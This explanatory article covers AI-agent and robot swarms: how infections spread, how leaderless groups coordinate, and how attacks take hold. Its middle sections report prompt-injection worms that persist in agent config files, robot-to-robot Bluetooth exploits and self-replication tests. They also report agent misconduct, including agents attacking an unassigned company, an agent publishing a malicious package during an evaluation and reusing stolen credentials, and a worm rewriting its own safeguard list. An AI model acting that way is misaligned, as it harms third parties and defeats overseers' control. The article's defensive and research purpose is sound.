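# Robots and AI agents that infect one another and act together without a central command

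## What does the scenario claim?

Writers on AI safety, robotics and science fiction have described a scenario in which a large population of machines comes to act as one entity with nobody directing it. The machines may be robots, or they may be AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model and tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out a task over many steps. In most versions, a change in one machine spreads to others, and the machines start to work together. No single machine has to be brilliant, unlike in the more familiar scenario of one computer that outthinks humanity.

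The scenario became news in the second half of 2026, after about 1,200 agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, organised themselves during a July test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this swarm "essentially acted as a fanatically devoted collective". He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. The AI safety researcher David Krueger used a stronger image in CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*. He compared swarms of agents to bees and added that a hive "may even be better viewed as having one single mind".

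Three claims sit inside statements like these, and people often run them together:

1. Infection: harmful code or text passes from machine to machine without a person's help.
2. Coordination: the machines act together with no central command, meaning no single person, program or machine whose orders the others need in order to act together.
3. Unity: the group becomes one agent, or even one mind.

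A group is unified in a weaker sense if it has goals of its own and acts on them, so that people can predict what it does by treating it as a single agent. It is unified in a stronger sense if it also has a mind with experiences of its own, which a group could lack and still be a single agent.

### The basic terms

A model is the trained core of an AI system, and its weights are the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Alexander Kugaevskikh, who teaches at ITMO University in Russia, explained in Sobaka.ru's *Разработчики ИИ предупреждают* that a model is a file of these numbers. Anyone can copy the file to a storage device with enough room, but running it takes suitable hardware, which for the largest models means a data centre. Each running copy is called an instance. A company can run thousands of instances at once, all with the same weights but each with its own memories and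 task, so "the same AI" may refer to one file or to many instances. This distinction helps explain reports of AI "replicating". In the tests described in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, models hacked into other machines, copied their own weights there and launched working replicas, which were new instances.

An agent differs from a chatbot mostly in how long it keeps working and how much it can do. A chatbot answers and then waits. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Amodei, describes systems that can take on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, and meanwhile browse the internet, order materials or give directions to people.

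A swarm is a large group of agents or robots whose joint behaviour comes mainly from their interactions with one another. News reports use the word more loosely. CBS News defines an AI swarm as any group of AIs that work together towards a shared goal, which would also include a team of programs under strict central control.

A worm is malicious code or text that copies itself from one system to the next without a person's help. A botnet is a set of infected machines that an operator can make act together. ČT24's *AI by mohla napadat i chytré spotřebiče, varuje Anthropic* describes one, Kimwolf, that included more than two million devices, mostly unbranded television boxes whose owners had no idea that hackers controlled them. Botnets long predate AI agents, but a news agency story in Business Standard, *Worries about AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenario* (2026),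 explains a botnet as "a network of AI bots linked together with malware", which conflates infection with AI coordination. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, pointed out in Sabin (2026), *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, that an ordinary botnet hijacks weak devices and costs little to run, while a swarm of AI agents needs models and computing power.

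A group's behaviour is emergent when no member shows it alone. Berard, writing for Penn State University, reports on a computer model of emergence by the physicist Igor Aronson and colleagues. The model imitates social amoebae, single-celled organisms that release a chemical messenger when food runs short and so gather into one multicellular body. Aronson calls the result "distributed artificial intelligence" because the units have no intelligence individually, yet together they respond to their surroundings and make decisions. Calling behaviour emergent does not explain what produces it or imply that the group has a mind.

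Superintelligence, finally, is a claim about performance. Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defines it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. The definition deliberately leaves open what a superintelligence is made of, so a set of networked computers would qualify. It also leaves open whether a superintelligence is conscious. Bostrom later called a system of many lesser minds a collective superintelligence.

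### How the claims come apart

A recent worm shows that infection doesn't require coordination. Sabin reports that researchers at the security company Calif used AI models to help build a worm that could hijack people's accounts on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service. It could read private messages and send itself to the victim's contacts without anyone clicking on anything. Because each hijacked account only has to send the worm on, it can spread even if infected accounts never exchange another signal.

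Infected machines that act together can still have a human commander. In 2016 criminals used Mirai, a botnet of routers and internet-connected cameras, to attack Sony's PlayStation Network. Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* recounts that the attack also hit Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and cut many users in the United States and Europe off from Amazon, Reddit and Twitter. The devices acted together because people directed them. The Sociable describes a working paper from the research organisation RAND on "robot insurgency", in which hostile groups similarly turn other people's robots against their owners. The same article says a buggy software update could also make robots misbehave. Thousands might then misbehave at the same moment without a commander or any coordination, each reacting separately to the same fault, so simultaneous behaviour alone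 is weak evidence that machines are working together.

Coordination without infection is common in nature, where ants link their bodies into floating rafts and birds flock to avoid predators. The best-known robotic example is a swarm of 1,024 Kilobots, puck-shaped machines on three thin legs, built by Radhika Nagpal's laboratory at Harvard. According to Akst, in *Collective Robot Behavior*, each robot detects others within 10 centimetres by measuring the strength of their infrared signals. Starting from four "seed" robots and following a few simple rules, the group arranges itself into a star or a letter K. No robot takes over another or passes it anything malicious. They coordinate because they all run rules that people wrote for the purpose.

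A coordinated group need not be a single agent. *Sans aucune règle, 37 petits robots finissent par bouger à l'unisson* (Adrien, 2026) describes 37 small connected robots that start out in disorder, with some vibrating one way, some another, and small waves running through the group. After a while, they all move to the same rhythm without a leader. Metronomes on a shared, movable board also fall into step, and the links between them fully explain why. Although the robots may look like a single creature, assuming that they jointly want something would not help anyone predict what they do.

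Machines that share a purpose may still fail to coordinate. The Oxford Internet Institute describes a study of the bots that edit Wikipedia, which trusted human editors run to improve the encyclopaedia. The bots follow established conventions but have no central management, and for years they undid one another's edits. So machines don't organise themselves just because they have no commander. What one machine does must also affect what the others do next in a useful way.

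A group can also become unified without an infection. Engineers at the University of Maryland deliberately spread a single artificial neural network across a swarm of robots so that the robots made decisions as one system. The University of Maryland's *When robots put their heads together* explains that the roboticist Michael Otte programmed the network's neurons to wait for neighbours that had fallen behind, because wireless messages get lost. Of all these cases, this one is the closest to several bodies with one brain.

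### What "no central command" can mean

In reports of machines acting with no central command, the phrase can mean that there is no central server, no fixed leader, or no human or program that set the goal. A system can lack one of these and still have the others.

Robots at the University of Utah work together without a central server, a computer through which the group's information or decisions must pass. Each robot watches its neighbours, estimates what the whole swarm is doing, and shares its estimate with the others until they agree. Techno-Science's *This swarm of robots can clean up its own ranks* reports that the robots detected abnormal behaviour in the group this way in tests on real machines.

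The RAnts, ant-like robots from another Harvard group, gather blocks into structures or take the structures apart. Livingstone's *Harvard engineers built ant-like robots that work together without central control* describes them as following trails of light much as ants follow scent. This is stigmergy, coordination through marks left in a shared environment. No RAnt leads the others, but a webcam tracks every robot, and the system calculates the trail each would have left and projects it onto the floor. The robots make decisions without central control, but the equipment they need to coordinate is centralized.

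In The Engineer's *Hive hopes*, the roboticist Alan Winfield stressed the second absence, that of a leader. He said ant colonies have no hierarchy and no "brain-ant" directing millions of others, whereas the robots that weld car bodies work under conventional top-down control. The modular robots that New Statesman reported on in 2017 fall in between. When two touch, they merge and one takes control of both, and the process repeats as more units join. The group always has a leader, but which robot leads depends on how they happened to meet. A later simulation by Aronson's team, of tiny robots that communicate by sound, produced groups both with and without a leader, depending on the robots' speed. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists built bee-like smart robots that swarm using sound waves*, slow-moving robots gathered into blobs around a synchronised centre that acted as a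 pacemaker, while faster ones formed snakes with no pacemaker.

Whether language-model agents can work together without a leader is in dispute. Kugaevskikh told Sobaka.ru that a system of many agents works only if it has an orchestrator, a large model that reads each request and passes it to the most suitable agent. The Utah robots show that this is not true of coordination in general. But robot swarms mostly perform simple tasks that their members can divide by position or by counting neighbours, so his claim may still hold for complicated work.

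The third absence, that of anyone who set the goal, is the rarest and matters most to the darker versions of the scenario. Kilobots move without a central brain or a human controller, as The Conversation's *Thousand-robot swarm assembles itself into shapes* says, but their shapes are preprogrammed. Kavli Foundation's *A Self-Organizing Thousand-Robot Swarm* reports the order that starts them off: "Now form the letter K." Researchers also choose whether the RAnts build or demolish. New Atlas' *Just call these tiny autonomous construction robots "antdroids"* explains that they do this by adjusting how strongly the robots cooperate and how readily they deposit or remove blocks.

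Sceptics make the same point about AI agents. In a story carried by Business Standard, they note that the supposedly rogue agents of 2026 were working towards goals that people had set. That seems right about the final goal but incomplete. Amodei objects that the OpenAI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that had nothing to do with their task. Agents can pursue a goal that people set by means that people did not choose, and a harmful collective would need no more freedom than that.

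### Where the idea comes from

The fear of machines taking control is older than the fear of swarms. In a 1951 speech quoted in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that intelligent machinery could one day "take control". The idea of swarms comes more from biology. Ants, termites and wasps build elaborate nests although each insect follows simple rules, and engineers saw this as a cheap way to do complicated jobs. Communications of the ACM gives the example of a plan by a group at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh to rebuild damaged reefs with underwater robots called "coralbots". David Corne, a computer scientist there, argued that the robots could do this without much planning or intelligence of their own.

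Military thinkers also took up the idea. In a 2014 report quoted by The Nation (2024), the defence analyst Paul Scharre predicted networks of autonomous weapons whose cooperation would produce "a coherent, intelligent whole". He expected the weapons to "vote" on how to attack. In predicting this "whole", Scharre goes from describing weapons that cooperate to describing a single entity within one sentence, as much later writing does.

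The idea had already appeared in Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), about a cloud of microscopic robots that learns, evolves and hunts people. The novel inspired Aronson's research on communicating particles, and Aronson says its robots "become self-organized and self-aware", as Berard reports. Aronson's own models self-organize but are not self-aware. In films, the robots more often have a central commander. In the *Terminator* series, which NDU Press (2015) cites among its end-of-the-world scenarios, a single system named Skynet controls the killer robots.

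AI research has paid less attention to groups. Amanda Prorok, a professor of collective intelligence and robotics at Cambridge, complained in 2025 that the field's basic textbooks still present the typical problem as one machine alone in its world. Gardner (2025) reports Prorok's view that intelligence "is not a single super-organism" and that engineers should build collectives of varied, specialised robots instead. In 2024, thirty AI experts had forecast something similar in *Nature Machine Intelligence*: networks of AI units that keep learning and share what they learn. They compared their vision to the Borg, the hive-minded cyborgs of *Star Trek*. Bug's *Budućnost u znaku kolektivne umjetne inteligencije* explains that, unlike the Borg, the units would keep their own goals and their independence from the collective. The experts counted this as a safety feature.

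Since 2025 the subject has moved from laboratory robots and novels to ordinary software. Companies that once offered chatbots that talked with one person at a time in separate conversations now deploy agents that run for long periods and send messages to other agents. Safety guidance now covers interactions between agents too. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Bengio, Kankanhalli, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes "Multi-Agent Stability" among ten principles for managing the risks of agents, alongside older concerns such as human oversight and the ability to interrupt a system.

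Language-model agents also differ from ants and Kilobots because they exchange text. A scent trail or an infrared pulse carries very little information, and the receiver can respond in only a few ways. A text message can contain a plan, a password or a division of labour. It can also contain an instruction that the receiving agent carries out and forwards to the next, so agents can infect each other through the same channel they use to coordinate.

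## Can robots and AI agents infect one another?

Robots and AI agents can infect one another, at least in tests. In 2026 a security researcher made one humanoid robot take over another through Bluetooth, and several teams have written messages that AI agents follow and then pass on. The robot attack exploited ordinary programming mistakes like those that let worms infect laptops. The messages work because language models cannot reliably distinguish instructions they should follow from text they should only treat as information.

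### Robots that attack robots

The two best-documented cases concern Unitree, a Chinese company whose walking robots are cheap enough for security researchers to buy and test. On 20 September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to put a new robot on their Wi-Fi. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that an attacker within radio range could take complete control of the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. Makris and Finisterre called the flaw "wormable" because an infected robot could scan for others nearby over Bluetooth and compromise them too.

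The UniPwn researchers showed that they could take over a robot, but only inferred that the attack could spread from one robot to another. The attack code they published just makes a robot restart, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027*, an entry in a public database of security flaws, lists no exploitation beyond a proof of concept. OECD's *Unitree Robot Bluetooth Flaw Exposes Thousands to Remote Takeover*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, nevertheless classes UniPwn as an incident in which harm occurred. It bases this on the fact that the flaw exists and that people use the robots, and it names no infected machine.

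Eleven months after UniPwn, Olivier Laflamme produced a first robot-to-robot infection, which TechRadar had considered unlikely in *Calm down everyone*. His attack, UniBLEed, published on 27 August 2026, chains together several flaws in the G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid that Unitree lists as a separate model. According to Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots but tested whether the attack could spread by itself on only two, in the same room.

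A test with two robots can show that one can infect the next, but it takes at least three to show that the infection keeps spreading. In *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, Paganini (2026) says it is unclear how far a chain reaction would spread in the real world, but notes that a warehouse or campus might have dozens of G1s close together. An intruder would control each robot's motors, camera and speaker. Laflamme warned that someone could switch off collision detection on a machine that weighs about 90 pounds.

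Unitree handled the two reports differently. Makris and Finisterre first contacted the company in May 2025, and it stopped answering them in July. On 29 September, after they had gone public, it announced that it had completed most of the fixes. In 2026 it closed a gap in its cloud service within about two months of Laflamme's report, before he published, and paid him a $5,000 bounty. That fix alone stops the exact attack he demonstrated, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). An attacker would now need an account linked to the target robot, or a key obtained earlier. On 1 September Unitree also released new firmware, the robot's built-in software. It reportedly blocks the attack, although Laflamme has not checked this himself, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026).

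Nobody has recorded an outbreak of either infection. CraftedSignal's *Unitree G1 EDU Firmware BLE Authentication Bypass and RCE* (2026) shows that UniBLEed's Bluetooth flaw was not on the standard list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. But an infection might go unnoticed. Makris warned that malicious code could sit in a robot's startup routine and send out data without the owner knowing.

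Bluetooth limits these attacks to robots that are near each other, but robots that share a cloud service can be exposed to one another at any distance. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes how a researcher known as tokay0 extracted a digital certificate from one Shark robot vacuum and used it to command another. In a day of watching one region of Amazon's cloud, tokay0 saw about 674,000 vacuums give the kind of reply linked to the command feature. The manufacturer fixed the fault by 20 July 2026. This was not a worm, because nothing copied itself, but a worm that exploited such a fault could spread between robots that are far apart.

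Unitree's robots have had a similar weakness. In a December 2025 talk listed by the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao reported that a cloud flaw let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. They also gained full control by giving the robots' own AI instructions it should not have followed.

### Messages that copy themselves

That last technique, prompt injection, involves hiding instructions in material that a language model will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the model carries them out. It works because a model receives its owner's orders, the pages it fetches and other agents' messages as one stream of text. The hidden text becomes infectious if it includes an instruction to copy it into whatever the model sends out.

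Researchers at Cornell Tech, the Technion and the software company Intuit showed in 2024 that AI agents can infect one another, in *Here Comes the AI Worm*. They named their worm Morris II, after a worm that caused chaos on the internet in 1988. According to IBM's *Peneliti mengembangkan 'worm' AI berbahaya yang menargetkan sistem AI generatif*, it passed between AI email assistants as text or inside an image, and could steal personal data and send spam. The researchers ran it only in a controlled setting. *Agent Smith*, another demonstration from 2024, spread a doctored image among simulated agents.

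These early infections did not last, because a poisoned email stops working once the assistant no longer retrieves it. The worms of 2026 also write themselves into files that an agent reloads, so they survive a restart. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes one that spreads this way between different agent systems without anyone clicking anything.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements. The researchers attacked OpenClaw, open-source software for running personal AI agents, which had more than 40,000 active instances. A trial counted as a success only if the targeted agent saved the malicious text in its own configuration, acted on it after a restart, and later passed it on during a routine conversation. Of 2,250 trials, 63% succeeded, with rates from 40% to 84% depending on the language model inside the agent. Among the ways of delivering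 the infection, an add-on that the agent installed had the highest success rate, at 82% across all models.

Zhang and colleagues also followed the worm from agent to agent for up to five steps, the most they tested. Infections that travelled as a link or an add-on stayed intact. The instructions became vaguer when each agent had to write them out itself. A "Coordinator directive" turned into a "Peer suggestion", and chains averaged three steps. A worm made of ordinary language therefore tends to weaken as it spreads, unless it can direct agents to a fixed copy.

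Some agents refused to run the harmful command but still passed the message on. Zhang and colleagues call them asymptomatic carriers. An agent that doesn't misbehave can therefore still spread the worm. Adding warnings to the agents' instructions helped only partly. The strictest wording cut the success rate from 65% to 37% on the four models in this test. Running the agent's tools in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment whose changes disappear afterwards, stopped the worm completely. OpenClaw already offers this setting, but none of the 82 public configuration files that the team could read had it switched on.

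All of this happened on an isolated test network. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread in practice because real channels carry other traffic that distracts from the malicious message, and because people may notice a strange request and step in.

A worm in Microsoft's Copilot for Word needs people to spread it. Håkon Måløy showed that hidden text in a document can make Copilot copy the same text into a new document (Joos, 2026, *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*). This happens only when someone uses the infected document as a source, so it spreads more slowly than a worm that spreads on its own, but the people spreading it cannot see the hidden text. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour and tried twice to fix it. Måløy published the findings after 144 days with no fix in place, but withheld the hidden text.

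### What has spread outside the laboratory

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, reviewed the evidence up to 5 August 2026 and separated laboratory demonstrations from real incidents. Matsuoka was looking for a catastrophe called "Order 66", in which a hidden instruction reaches many agents, lies dormant, and then makes them all destructive on a signal. The name comes from the command in *Star Wars* that turns an army on those it protects. Matsuoka found that researchers had demonstrated each part and that some parts had appeared in real incidents, but found no public record of the whole sequence.

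However, real worms have started to exploit AI agents. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes two, Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma, that spread in May and June 2026 through packages, the ready-made components that programmers download. Mini Shai-Hulud compromised more than 170 packages, and attackers stole some login credentials from two OpenAI employees' devices. Miasma put hidden entry points into 32 packages from the software company Red Hat and led the code-hosting site GitHub to disable 73 Microsoft repositories. The worms exploited the configuration files of AI coding assistants, including Claude Code and Cursor, to keep running. Like AgentWorm, they used a file that an agent trusts every time it starts, but they were malicious programs rather than messages that persuade one agent to persuade the next.

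In another case, SC Media reports that an Anthropic agent, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package in a public library of Python software during an evaluation. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them exposed credentials, which the agent used to enter a security company's infrastructure. The agent was trying to complete its evaluation task and was not working for an outside attacker.

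### How far an infection can spread

A simple model from the study of epidemics shows when an infection takes hold and when it fizzles out. Let i be the share of machines that are infected at a given moment, so that 1 − i is the share that are not. Then:

di/dt = βi(1 − i) − γi

The left-hand side is the speed at which the infected share changes. The spreading rate, β (beta), is the number of machines that one infected machine would infect per day if no others were infected. The formula multiplies by 1 − i because, as the infection spreads, more attempts reach machines that already have it. Owners clean infected machines at the rate γ (gamma), and a cleaned machine can be infected again.

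Suppose β is 0.6 and γ is 0.2. At first almost every machine is uninfected, so the infected share, i, grows at a rate of about 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 per day and doubles in less than two days. As fewer uninfected machines remain, each infected machine infects fewer others. Growth stops when new infections only replace the ones that owners clean, which happens when β(1 − i) = γ. The infected share is then i = 1 − γ/β = 1 − 0.2/0.6, or about 67%. If γ exceeds β, owners clean machines faster than the infection spreads, and it dies out no matter how many machines were infected at the start.

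| Case | β | γ | Share infected in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.6 | 0.2 | 67% |
| Owners clean twice as fast | 0.6 | 0.4 | 33% |
| Infection spreads half as fast | 0.3 | 0.2 | 33% |
| Cleaning outpaces spread | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0% |

Identical software raises β, because an attack that works on one machine works on the next. NVD's *CVE-2025-35027*, the US government's record of UniPwn, notes that the affected Unitree models share firmware, so a Go2 could in principle infect an H1. In a fleet with mixed software, more attempts would fail.

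Short radio range lowers β, since a robot can infect only those it comes near. A G1 in a crowded warehouse might be able to infect dozens of others, while one alone in a university laboratory has none within range. The model assumes that any machine can reach any other, so it fits one crowded building better than the world's stock of robots. A Bluetooth worm could infect most of the robots in one warehouse and never reach the next warehouse unless somebody moved an infected robot there.

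Patching a robot does more than wiping it, which raises γ but leaves the robot open to reinfection. If owners patch a share p of all machines so that they can't be infected, the infection can grow only while β(1 − p) is greater than γ. In the starting example, patching just over two-thirds of the machines would end the outbreak even if owners wiped the rest no faster than before.

Robots often lack patches for known flaws. The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, found confirmed evidence of a fix for only 127 of 255 flaws specific to robots, compared with 90% of those in AI software, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. Makris warned that malicious code could also stop a robot from installing new firmware, which would make the infection harder to remove. The updates themselves may be unsafe. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-1442*, outsiders could alter Unitree's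 firmware updates and the robots would still accept them. In February 2026, this problem appeared to affect the company's whole product range.

Cheap household gadgets are even harder to patch. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Scripps News, in *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*, that the only way to patch a home router is to throw it away and buy a new one. In the model, that puts the recovery rate γ close to zero. The long-run share of infected devices depends only on the ratio of γ to the infection rate β, so even a slow infection can reach nearly all such devices if nobody cleans them. Anthropic expects an AI worm on household devices to double over days rather than minutes, which would leave time to react but help little if owners had no way to do so.

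For AI agents, β depends on who exchanges messages with whom, not on distance. Zhang and colleagues applied a version of the same model to 40,000 OpenClaw agents, each in contact with five others per round. If operators cleaned 5% of infected agents per round, the infection settled at 95% to 97%. If they cleaned half, it still settled at 37% to 58%, depending on the language model. With one contact per round and half of infected agents cleaned, the infection died out. These projections use success rates from the laboratory, so the percentages are probably too high. The effect of the number of contacts should be more robust, and it suggests that limiting which agents can message each other may work where cleaning alone does not.

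Mixing different systems does not guarantee safety either. Matsuoka gives an invented example with two classes of agent, neither of which could sustain an infection by itself. Because the two classes also infect each other, each infection leads to an average of 1.092 new ones, just enough for the outbreak to grow. Isolating the agents from outside contacts and making the infection less persistent reduces that average to 0.381.

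AI also weakens the protection that varied software gives. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws they exploit stops it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that uses a language model to work out a separate attack for each machine. Patching one flaw doesn't stop such a worm, because it can look for another. The researchers released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 Linux servers, Windows computers and smart devices, which they had given common weaknesses. In seven days it copied itself to 20.4 machines on average, and it exploited three flaws that had become public only after the model's training ended. Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026) reports that only 44% of individual attempts to break in succeeded, but the worm still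 spread because many copies kept trying in parallel.

### What an infection brings with it

An infection gives an attacker access to many machines and puts the same instruction on all of them, but it does not provide a plan for using them together. If UniBLEed had spread through a warehouse, every G1 would have run the attacker's code. Somebody would still have had to work out what each robot should do, as the operator of a botnet must. Zhang and colleagues tested one version of their worm that made each infected agent fetch new orders from a web address. The worm spread without a commander, but the agents relied on whoever controlled the address for those orders.

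The worm built by Guan and colleagues could plan its own attacks only because it carried a language model. It ran the model on infected machines with powerful graphics chips, and weaker infected machines sent their queries to them. Without that hardware, planning is much harder to spread. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes a test in which a model called GLM-5.2 had to spread across eight simulated Android devices that Anthropic had deliberately left open. It reached all eight in four of five trials. GLM-5.2 was far too large for the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each device. None of the other models tested could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2. According to Scripps News, Anthropic estimates that small models could match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026.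 Larger models have already improved. In the self-replication tests that Live Science covered, success rates for Anthropic's leading models rose from 6% to 81% within a year.

The ability to plan doesn't give a worm a purpose of its own. Help Net Security reports that the worm from Guan and colleagues found a list of forbidden addresses in its own code and rewrote it without being prompted. Its makers lost a safeguard, but the change served the goal they had given the worm, which was to spread to more machines.

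## How can many machines act together with no one in command?

Members of a group can act together without a commander by following identical local rules, leaving marks for one another, passing messages along, waiting until enough of them favour one option, or using a formal procedure for reaching agreement. These methods don't explain where the group's goal comes from. In nearly every engineered example, people supply it.

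### Local rules

The Kilobots at Harvard show how much a group can do when each member reacts only to its neighbours. Each robot contains about $15 worth of parts, including a processor roughly as smart as a calculator, according to KQED's *Can A Thousand Tiny Swarming Robots Outsmart Nature?* It can measure how far away a nearby robot is, but not in which direction. To form the letter K, 1,024 of them go through these steps:

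1. A researcher sends every robot the same program and a picture of the K, then places four "seed" robots to mark where the letter should start.
2. The seeds start a count that goes up by one each time a robot passes it on, so each robot's number shows roughly how far it is from the seeds.
3. Robots on the outside of the crowd, which can tell from their neighbours' numbers that they are on the edge, set off a few at a time and follow the edge round to the seeds.
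4. A moving robot calculates its position from its distances to at least three robots that already have one.
5. Once inside the K, the robot stops when it is about to leave the shape again, or when it comes up against a stationary robot with the same number as its own.

The robots fill in the letter in layers over about 12 hours. Nobody assigns them places, and they pack together a little differently each time. Among a thousand cheap robots, some inevitably stall, drift or cause traffic jams, but nearby robots detect the problem and correct for it. The Kavli Foundation reports that the team proved mathematically that the rules each robot follows lead to the right overall shape.

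### Marks left for others

A Kilobot reacts to the robots beside it at that moment, while stigmergy lets a member of a group react to what another did earlier, even if the two never meet. The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the term in 1959 to explain how termites build, according to Theraulaz and Bonabeau's *A Brief History of Stigmergy* (1999). Termites drop scented pellets of soil more or less at random. When a pile happens to reach a critical size, its scent attracts more termites, whose pellets make it more attractive, and the pile grows into a pillar.

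The scent also fades. If there are too few termites, it disappears before the next one comes past, and no pillar forms however long they work. A larger group builds pillars even though each termite behaves the same way. If AI agents behave similarly, a test with ten of them could miss something that a thousand would do.

Marks can also differ in kind. Paper wasps are about ten times as likely to add a cell where three walls already stand as where only two do, which keeps the comb compact. But anyone who can alter the marks can redirect the work. When a researcher made a hole in the neck of a mud funnel that a solitary wasp was building, the wasp built a second funnel on top of the first, because the hole resembled the one at which construction normally starts.

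Stigmergy can work without insects. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) summarises a general account by the researcher Francis Heylighen, in which it needs only an agent, a medium, a trace that lasts in the medium, and a rule that links the trace to a later action. A shared file or web page can be the medium. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) describes AI agents that coordinated through labelled marks on somebody else's wiki.

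Language-model agents can even coordinate this way without being told that other agents exist. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a shared store for notes. The instructions described the store as a place to save intermediate work and mentioned no other agents. Two of the four each had half of the same problem. In one run, the first agent had to add up the digits of 861298 and the second those of 659838, and both had to report the product of the two sums. Neither could see the other's number. Each saved its own sum, found the other's when it checked the store again, and multiplied 34 by 39 to get 1,326.

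Both agents in the pair answered correctly in 49 of 50 runs in one version of the experiment and in 47 of 50 in a second, separately built version. When each agent had a private store instead of a shared one, they never both answered correctly. With a one-sentence instruction to check the workspace again before submitting, agents running GPT-6 Astra read one another's entries in all 50 runs. Without it, they did so in only one run, because they looked at the workspace once, while it was still empty, and did not look again.

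The experiment shows that agents can pass information through a store that nobody described as a way to communicate, but not that they meant to communicate. The task text gave the missing number a name, and the other agent had saved it under that name, so an agent only had to recognise something it needed. The researchers had also designed the two halves of the work to fit together, so the agents did not have to divide it up themselves.

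### Messages passed from neighbour to neighbour

Marks stay where they are until a machine finds them, so a group that needs to spread news quickly can have each member pass it on instead. Suppose one machine has a message and every informed machine tells one new machine per round. The number of informed machines doubles each round and reaches 2¹⁰ = 1,024 after 10 rounds.

This method is as fast as any in which each informed machine contacts one other per round, but it is fragile. Every machine must know in advance which others to tell. If the machine that receives the message in the first round breaks down before passing it on, the 511 others that depend on it, almost half the network, never get it. *Asymptotically Optimal Randomized Rumor Spreading* (Doerr and Fouz, 2010) describes a sturdier alternative in which each informed machine contacts another at random.

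Random contact takes longer because more and more calls go to machines that already have the message. Near the end, there is about a 37% chance that nobody contacts a given uninformed machine in a round. The number still waiting therefore shrinks to 37% of its previous size each time, and reaching the last ones adds about ln(1,024), or 7, rounds. The total for n machines is roughly:

log₂(n) + ln(n)

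For 1,024 machines, that is 10 + 6.9, or about 17 rounds. *Randomized Rumor Spreading Revisited (Long Version)* (2023) gives bounds that put the average between about 16 and 20 rounds. A million machines would need about 34 rounds, so the number of rounds only doubles when the network grows nearly a thousandfold. A large leaderless network can therefore spread an order almost as easily as a small network can, if its members can reach one another freely.

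Computer networks have used such methods since the 1980s. *Epidemic Algorithms for Replicated Database Maintenance* (Demers, Gealy and colleagues, 1989) describes the difficulty of keeping copies of a directory identical across several hundred servers on Xerox's internal network. When two servers' copies differed, the system mailed the correct entry to every other server. With 300 servers, this could produce 90,000 messages in a night, enough to bring down email and file transfers. The team switched off the mass mailing and had each server regularly compare its copy with that of another server, usually a nearby one, and resolve any differences. Corrections still reached every server, and no central machine had to track which servers had received them.

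Spreading a message doesn't help a group choose between rival proposals. On Xerox's network, the newest entry replaced any older one. That works for a directory, but a group choosing between plans can't assume the latest one is the best.

### Decisions by quorum

Honeybees choose between rival proposals when a swarm of up to 10,000 leaves its old hive and needs a new home. Several hundred scouts look for hollow trees while the rest wait in a cluster on a branch. In American Scientist (2006), Thomas Seeley, Kirk Visscher and Kevin Passino explain how the scouts decide:

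1. A scout that finds a possible site returns and dances to show where it is. An excellent site may earn 100 or more circuits of the dance, a mediocre one about a dozen.
2. Other scouts follow the dance and inspect the site for themselves. They dance for it only if they also find it good.
3. Each scout keeps returning to its site, but dances about 15 circuits fewer after every visit, so support for a poor site soon dries up.
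4. When about 15 scouts are at one site at the same time, they return to the swarm and signal the others to warm up their flight muscles.

The shrinking dances magnify small differences in quality. A bee that starts with 90 circuits performs 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315, while one that starts with 30 performs 30 + 15 = 45. A threefold difference in the first dance becomes a sevenfold difference in the total. *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* describes another mechanism, a "stop signal" that a scout may give to a bee dancing for a rival site. A bee that receives several of these signals goes back to being undecided.

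A honeybee swarm leaves for a new nest site once enough scouts, a quorum, are at that site, even if the scouts have not all agreed on it. Seeley and colleagues tested this on a nearly treeless island by putting five identical nest boxes side by side, so that the visiting scouts spread out and no box filled up quickly. Four swarms took 442 minutes on average to leave for the site, compared with 196 minutes when there was only one box. If the swarms had been waiting for the dancing scouts to agree on a location, the extra boxes should have made little difference.

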